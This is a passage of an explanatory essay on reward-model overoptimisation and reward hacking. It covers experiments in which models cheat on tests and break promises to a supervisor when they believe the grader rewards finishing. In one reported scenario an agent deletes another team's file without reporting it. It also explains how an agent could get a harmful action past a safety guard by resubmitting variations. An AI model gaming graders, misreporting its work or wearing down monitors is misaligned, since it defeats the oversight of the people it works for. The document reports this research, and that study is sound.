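Before 2022, the argument that strong optimisation makes a flawed target fail rested mostly on thought experiments and simple probability models. Chatbot training then let researchers measure the effect. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and optimise the chatbot for the reward model's scores. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and researchers can choose how strongly to optimise for its scores.

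### A proxy under increasing pressure

To find out when a proxy fails, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, but paying people to judge enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to mark the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those pairs. After optimising a language model against a proxy, they could score every answer with the gold model.

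The experiments applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as the recommender in the earlier example picks the top video. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using a quantity known as KL divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average the results. If the optimised model always gives an answer that the original gave one time in ten, the divergence is ln(10), or 2.3 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, as a bit is for logarithms to base 2.) For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

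KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 nats. The term ln n is Yudkowsky's optimisation power in nats instead of bits, and the amount subtracted from it is always less than 1.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

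reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average score counts as zero. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws lower the score again.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, so the best distance is d = α ÷ 2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.3, which are invented values:

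| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Comparing about 43 answers gives the best result. Comparing 60,000 would do little better than taking the first answer, even though the proxy score would keep rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This makes it much less likely that the formula merely fits the data they already had.

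### What moves the peak

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, and the larger model did not exploit the proxy's flaws any more than the smaller one. The experiment covered only these two sizes, though, and both models were far weaker than those of 2026.

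Reinforcement learning produced much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure that different methods apply, because a model can change its wording in ways that add to divergence but affect neither score.

Developers often penalise a chatbot during training for diverging from the original model. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

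They expected more from collecting new human comparisons as training proceeds. If a developer retrains the proxy k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd × ln k. Retraining four times would add about 1.4βd. Retraining produces this gain by correcting the proxy in places the original data did not cover, so it does not address random error in the scores.

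Gao and colleagues used the four kinds of Goodhart failure to interpret the curves. Random bell-curve error alone could not have made the gold score fall, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and still rewards it when answers become far too long.

This is the clearest experimental support for treating optimisation as the source of danger. Best-of-n does not change the language model, so the damage cannot come from a motive the model acquired during optimisation. The main weakness is that the gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not capture the mistakes human raters make, including any preference for answers that only look right. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves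 might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged which answers were better, and the reinforcement learning formula again fitted the results, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Answer quality still declined after correcting for length, so length was not the only cause.

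*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the part of the curve where the true score falls as the proxy score rises. Before the true score peaks, optimising still improves it, though by less than the proxy score indicates. The practical difficulty is finding the peak without a gold model.

### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy's average accuracy does not show how it will behave under strong optimisation. In the recommender example, strong selection found either better videos or only frauds, depending on the kind of errors in the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which also treats the score as true quality plus an error.

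The result depends on how common very large errors are. Human height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people have thousands of times the average. More precisely, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a model can reach any average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and giving answers that are no better on average. Penalising divergence does not rule this out.

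For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The original model then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 about once in a million times. A new model could copy the original 99 per cent of the time and give one of these answers the other 1 per cent. Its average score would rise by at least about 10, but its KL divergence from the original would be only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.84 for choosing the best of 16 answers. If the new model instead gave an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, and copied the original the rest of the time, it would make the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

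When errors follow a bell curve, this strategy incurs a prohibitive penalty. If the standard deviation is 1, an error above 1,000 is so unlikely that producing one in 1 per cent of answers would incur a penalty of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

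They then tested two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by having them score tens of thousands of random strings and ordinary chatbot answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. Producing the best string 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

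The theorem therefore describes a possible failure, but these two models did not appear to be at risk of it. It also proves only that such a policy exists, and training might well produce a different one. A developer can rule out the failure by capping the reward.

The reassuring half of the result also has a weakness, because real errors are probably related to quality. For example, padding an answer to three times its proper length raises its score but makes it worse. If errors were unrelated to quality, selecting for a high score could not make the answers worse on average. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve eventually falls below its starting point, which suggests that some errors came at the expense of quality, at least in their experiments.

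### Limiting how far ahead training looks

In these experiments, each answer received one score. But an agent takes many steps, and an early step can change how a later one is scored. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this kind of reward hacking.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, for example, the model can write ten correct tests that all use such triangles, and a program that always answers "yes" will pass them.

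Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from all the steps. The tests counted for one-tenth as much as the code. Suppose that thorough and lazy tests both score 1 for correctness, while the code passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all the lazy ones. The totals are then

thorough tests: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 = 0.7

lazy tests: 0.1 × 1 + 1.0 = 1.1

Training therefore favours lazy tests. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", gives each step credit only for its own reward. Either set of tests earns 0.1, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier. For tasks that need foresight, an overseer adds a reward for steps that look useful for the future. The model can learn to carry out long plans this way, but only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance.

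In ten runs of each method, ordinary training led the model to write lazy tests and programs that scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the programs scored lower during training but were better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they thought this might have subtly affected what it learned.

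*MONA* also describes a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first for a second reward. This became more likely the more steps ahead the training optimised. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the game, reports cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and none under MONA.

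Approval in MONA must depend on whether a step looks sensible, not on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes, multi-step cheating returned. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. A model trained this way is also unlikely to find a brilliant strategy that its overseer cannot recognise. Their example was AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder until later in the game. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

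The experiment supports both accounts of the danger. The same model with the same flawed rewards cheated or didn't cheat depending on how training assigned credit, so the form of the optimisation mattered as well as the flaw in the rewards. But the harmful part of the optimisation taught the model to arrange its own future, which is close to what earlier writers had feared in agents. Bengio and colleagues also suggested shorter planning horizons as one way to make AI systems less agentic.

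### When cheating spreads

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that learning to cheat on coding tests could affect a model's behaviour far beyond those tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), summarise this and related work as finding that training models on open reward hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those used in training. Their explanation is that the models came to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

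Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model can then learn the shortcut without learning to go against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

If cheating spreads in this way, a flawed test lets bad programs through and may also change how the model behaves in unrelated situations, so developers need to consider both effects when they judge the test. This result links the agency and optimisation framings more directly than the over-optimisation curves do, because optimising for a faulty score produces a general disposition. The model hasn't necessarily acquired a goal, since a habit of ignoring the purpose of instructions could spread in the same way.

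Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

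Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Agents also carried cheating over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when Vaid gave them a different problem and an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

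Vaid's experiments show that when one agent finds a weakness in a test, that weakness can affect far more work than the agent could do alone. Developers who test agents one at a time may greatly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat. The experiments do not show what stronger training does, because the agents learned from what they read and not from a reward.

### Testing for reward-seeking

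A model that scores well in training may be doing what its developers want, or it may be doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changed too.

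They began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether a Python program should use single or double quotation marks. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones. For the other, they said the opposite. Then

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

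If the first copy uses double quotes in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

The researchers had first tried documents about one authority at a time, which didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The documents had changed its behaviour without changing whom it was trying to please. Setting two authorities against each other largely removes this problem.

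To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers thought its training had been less successful because the original model already favoured the grader.

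They then applied the test to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was set against. The increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or against EU law, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to all authorities.

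A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. An early version of the model broke its promise 40 per cent of the time after the first set and 24 per cent after the second. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high after the first set as after the second for the early version, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one.

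The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any invented documents. Most of the change therefore came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its word. This is useful if developers can always reward honesty, but it is a weak reason to trust the model, which may stop being honest when it predicts that something else will earn the reward.

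Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by changing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that method of cheating.

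This is the strongest evidence so far that reward pressure can produce something like a motive. It also challenges the claim that reward is not the target, since the late o3 version changed its behaviour according to what it believed would earn reward. It is not the full counterexample Turner had asked for, because nobody tested whether the model would try to tamper with its reward in varied situations. The definition also includes a model that pleases its grader to achieve some other goal.

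The evidence for growth comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked several other explanations, such as that later versions recalled the documents better, and found that none adequately explained the results.

### How often agents cheat

These experiments follow a single model as the pressure on it changes. Public comparisons show how often finished products cheat but give less evidence of why. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports results from the company's own safety tests. For reward hacking, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios.

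*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which no one had asked it to do. It finished without reporting the deletion.

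Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent, too close to Astra's rate for the difference to mean much. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range of cheating rates in July 2026, when it reviewed cybersecurity tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and none of its prompts asked the models to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 attempts, according to *最新安全评估报告*,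 a Chinese news report on the findings (茄子, 2026). AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and expected it to miss some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

The report adds that AISI thought cheating depended heavily on how developers trained a model, not only on how capable it was. Gray Swan's results are consistent with this, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least despite being among the most capable models. If strong optimisation always led to cheating, we would expect the most capable models to cheat most.

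Neither set of tests can measure the effect of pressure itself, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training, and their developers don't publish enough for anyone to separate these causes. A low rate of cheating could mean that a developer used better tests in training, penalised cheating afterwards, or taught the model to care about what users want. Højmark and colleagues' results give a reason to identify the cause, because a model that avoids cheating only when it expects a penalty might score as low as one that would avoid it anyway.

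### Why a trait spreads during training

Researchers have also tried to predict when training will produce reward-seeking. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

A simplified calculation, not taken from the essay, shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 100 updates, and each update makes whatever earned the reward 1.2 times as strong. A model can earn reward through a habit that works in only one environment, or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. This general strategy starts out a million times weaker than each habit.

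With one environment, the habit and the general strategy both gain strength in all 100 updates, so the general strategy remains a million times weaker. When the same 100 updates are spread over ten environments, each habit gains strength in only ten of them and becomes about 6 times as strong as it was. The general strategy gains strength in all 100 and becomes about 83 million times as strong as it was, so it ends up roughly 13 times as strong as any habit.

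The calculation exaggerates the advantage because it assumes that habits from one environment are useless in the others. It also leaves out helpfulness, or trying to do what users want, which is a general strategy too. If every grader rewarded exactly what users wanted, both strategies would gain strength equally often, and variety would give reward-seeking no advantage over helpfulness. But if the grader rewards a cheat and gives an honest attempt nothing in 5 of the 100 updates, reward-seeking gains strength 100 times and helpfulness 95 times. If they began equal, reward-seeking ends up 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as strong.

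On this account, Goodhart's law applies to a model's motives as well as its answers. A reward that is right 95 per cent of the time may still favour models that earn it for the wrong reason. Training on more varied tasks does not solve the problem unless the graders are also accurate.

The result also depends on the model's initial tendencies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that a model already has. If helpfulness began ten times as strong as reward-seeking in the example above, it would still be about four times as strong at the end. Developers might therefore do more good by shaping a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning than by correcting them afterwards. With 15 faulty updates instead of 5, however, reward-seeking would still end up stronger than helpfulness.

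## 2025 and 2026: agency returns to the centre of the debate

A model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards can do only limited damage if it only answers questions. From 2025, companies increasingly sold AI agents, which use a customer's accounts and files to carry out tasks. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders through a web browser. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and produce spreadsheets and slide shows.

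These products weakened the safeguard of human review, which had protected the developer in Veedrac's story, who read the paperclip program and decided not to run it. A customer who lets an agent send emails and place orders will not check each email and order first. People also bought agents because they would pursue a task until it was finished, which made it harder to doubt that an agent was trying to do something than it had been with a text predictor.

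*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers co-written by Peter Salib, argued that language models had weakened the classic case for AI risk. The models had learned to reason mostly by imitating people, so their goals seemed vaguely human, and they didn't appear to maximise anything. But developers had begun to add a second phase of training, which rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, learned in a similar way and came up with strategies that people found alien. The essay warned that models trained like this may drift away from the human-like goals they started with.

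The same essay gives a reason to worry about even agents whose goals stay human-like. People are fairly well aligned with one another but still fight wars over scarce resources, and AI agents might compete with people in the same way. Salib proposes a legal remedy that would begin by letting sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits, so that both sides would have more to gain from cooperating.

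### An AI that explains and predicts

Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to stop making AI more agentic, and proposed Scientist AI as an alternative. It would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The system would be designed to explain why people wrote what they did, instead of learning to imitate or please them.

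The main safety use of Scientist AI would be to screen the actions of AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. Scientist AI would not need a goal of its own, since it would only estimate a probability.

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder from a company's server. One theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, is that nobody uses the folder, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. The other, with a probability of 10 per cent, is that the payroll software still reads it, in which case the chance of harm is 50 per cent. The overall estimate is

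0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051

With a limit of 1 per cent, the guard blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the theory it rated most probable would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed it. This is why Bengio and colleagues want the system to consider several theories.

The design partly answers the claim that capable systems without goals are also dangerous. In Veedrac's story, the predictor searched for a good answer and found a program that could start a catastrophe. A system that only returns probabilities doesn't need to invent such a program. But a user could reintroduce the search by asking how likely each of a million plans is to succeed and then carrying out the one with the highest probability. Even if every answer were accurate, that plan could still succeed by hurting people, because the user asked only about success.

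The guard also faces optimisation pressure from the agent it checks. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop a single harmful proposal, but if the agent can submit 50,000 independent variations, about five will get through on average, and the chance that none does is less than 1 per cent. The agent can get a harmful action approved without intending to fool anyone, simply by revising its proposal until the guard accepts it. Stopping the agent after five rejections would reduce the chance of a mistaken approval to about one in 2,000.

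A Scientist AI guard would have no stake in the outcome, so it would have no reason to conspire with the agent or resist its operators. It could still be wrong, however, and strong selection for actions it approves would find the harmful ones it misjudges as safe. Bengio and colleagues offered a research plan, not a finished system, and no one yet knows whether a model can be trained to give accurate probabilities of harm for actions that people don't understand.

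### Do powerful systems need coherent goals?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that powerful AI would push hard towards goals that nobody chose. Developers train a modern AI until it succeeds at difficult tasks, rather than writing its goals into it, and a system that succeeds at such tasks must be good at getting round obstacles. The goals it ends up with may be only loosely connected to what the training rewarded. People, for example, evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's equivalent of sweeteners to be much stranger and to leave no place for humans.

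Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a different view in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre. He accepts that such a country might be able to take over the world, but rejects the claim that it would inevitably try.

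In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi quoted much of Amodei's essay and replied point by point. In the quoted passages, Amodei objects that the case for inevitable power-seeking treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. He thinks it assumes that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas the models Anthropic studies are psychologically more complicated.

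Amodei then defends a more moderate argument. AI systems develop many unexpected behaviours. Some will be focused and persistent, particularly as developers train systems to stay on course through longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive. A model might draw conclusions from science fiction about machines that rebel, reason that humanity should not survive, or simply develop a power-seeking personality. Amodei doesn't say which of these will happen, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He also doubts that good AIs would reliably restrain bad ones, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models, so they could fail together.

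Yudkowsky answered that the number of goals is irrelevant. Early writers gave their imaginary AI one goal to make the argument easier to follow, and an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would behave much like an AI with one goal. This is correct but incomplete. If an AI can fully satisfy 99 of its 100 goals with a tiny share of the world's resources, the hundredth can still give it a use for all the rest. But one of the hundred might also be a strong objection to harming people. Whether an AI is dangerous depends on what its goals are and how much weight each one has, so counting them can't settle the question.

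Amodei's better point is that an AI may pursue a goal without doing everything that would help achieve it. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would make its program more likely to get written and still not be moved to do it, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the chance that code exists. People are often like this. Zvi expects sufficiently advanced systems to lose this trait, because he sees psychological complexity as a way of coping with limitations and thinks an AI will act closer to optimally as it overcomes them. He adds that power is useful to agents that follow virtues or rules as well as to those that calculate consequences. That may be so, but a rule can also forbid the most effective means of gaining power, and Zvi gives little reason to think that greater ability would always weaken such rules.

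Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Zvi quotes, complained that Amodei demands definitive proof that AI will destroy the world before changing course, when developers ought to show that it won't. Amodei's own moderate argument strengthens this complaint, since most people would want more than a plausible hope of safety from any other technology with a recognised chance of killing everyone.

### How much power would an agent want?

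*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers a more careful, philosophical counterpart to Amodei's objection. It separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad argues that the usual arguments establish only something weaker. He would find money useful for many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

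Thorstad accepts that training can produce misaligned goals, but he doubts that the errors will be large enough to matter. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not a threat. His doubt rests partly on the fact that language models understand instructions much better than the simple systems in most published examples. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence about how agents will act. Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 presumably knew that breaking a promise was wrong, but it usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

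He also criticises Alex Turner's theorem about power-seeking, which relies on counting the options that remain open to an agent. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in any of four final states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the agent will prefer being switched off only one time in four. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. With 97 such states and the same three alternatives, the agent will choose Dreamland 97 times in 100.

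Therefore, either developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do. Thorstad finds the second conclusion more natural, and it undermines the attempt to predict resistance to shutdown by counting states. His argument is strong against the claim that almost any capable agent would disempower humanity, but much weaker against Amodei's moderate version, which requires only that a few agents out of a great many turn out badly.

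### The "hot mess" experiments

Researchers had argued about coherence for years with few measurements. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the assumption that a superintelligent AI would consistently pursue its goals "supercoherence", and pointed out that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" of changing aims and self-defeating behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. Sohl-Dickstein was a co-author, and the work began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

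They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose two coding agents' work has to pass the same ten tests. One agent always passes the same nine and fails the tenth. The other passes each test in 90 per cent of its attempts, and its failures are random. Both have an error of 0.1. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. For the second, each test contributes a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 ÷ 0.1, or 0.9.

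Hägele and colleagues used this measure for SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software problems. For two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA on science and MMLU on general knowledge, they used a related measure based on KL divergence. They also asked models safety questions, such as how they would feel about being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

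The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and in most cases slightly reduced incoherence. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

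The effect of model size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy MMLU questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This was a direct attempt to build something like Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimiser, although with a very simple objective.

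Averaging several answers to the same question reduced error-incoherence. This divides the variance by the number of answers, so if an error consists of 0.01 bias and 0.09 variance, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 90 to 50 per cent. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as deleting a folder.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. If so, they argue, research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important than research on constraining a perfect optimiser. They reason that better models will reduce both variance and accidental departures from the training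 objective, but not errors in the objective itself.

### What the measurements leave open

RobertM made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting to the word "incoherence". A model that almost never makes mistakes counts as highly incoherent if its few mistakes are random, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. On the coding measure, if a model passes a single test in a share p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. An agent that passes 999 times in 1,000 scores 0.999, so it counts as highly incoherent even though it is very reliable. The score also doesn't show whether the agent has a goal.

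RobertM also thought the results on model size were too mixed to support the paper's emphasis, and that a small network's failure to follow a path reflected a lack of ability rather than a wrong aim. An AI hiding its intentions could look friendly and slightly erratic for as long as anyone was measuring it. Another commenter pointed out that good strategy sometimes requires randomness. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably, and so would look incoherent on a measure like this one.

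Replying under RobertM's post, a member of the research team agreed with some of this and described what the team had measured as consistency of errors across samples. The team member also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, and promised a revision. Later versions of the paper and its summary use the narrower term "error-incoherence".

David Johnston defended the experiments in the same discussion. If an AI had strong general abilities but the wrong goal, he argued, it should fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Random failures are therefore some evidence that a model's abilities have not outrun its alignment. He called this evidence extremely weak for much more capable AI, which seems fair, because it concerns ordinary mistakes and is very little help in predicting what an agent would do if it had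 a reason to behave differently in a test.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make any of them seem plausible. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, even if the models were not losing track of anything. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule out this explanation.

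A third response accepts the finding but separates three kinds of failure within it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that loses track of an early instruction, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that understands the situation and still chooses badly. Researchers could tell these apart by experiment, without settling what the agent ultimately wants. They could repeat the forgotten instruction just before the critical decision, or give the agent a tool for asking questions, and see which failures remain. The essay predicts that forgetting is the most common cause. It also argues that blundering agents are a more pressing danger than scheming ones, because companies are already connecting error-prone agents to systems people depend on.

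### How a flawed target could produce a power-seeking agent

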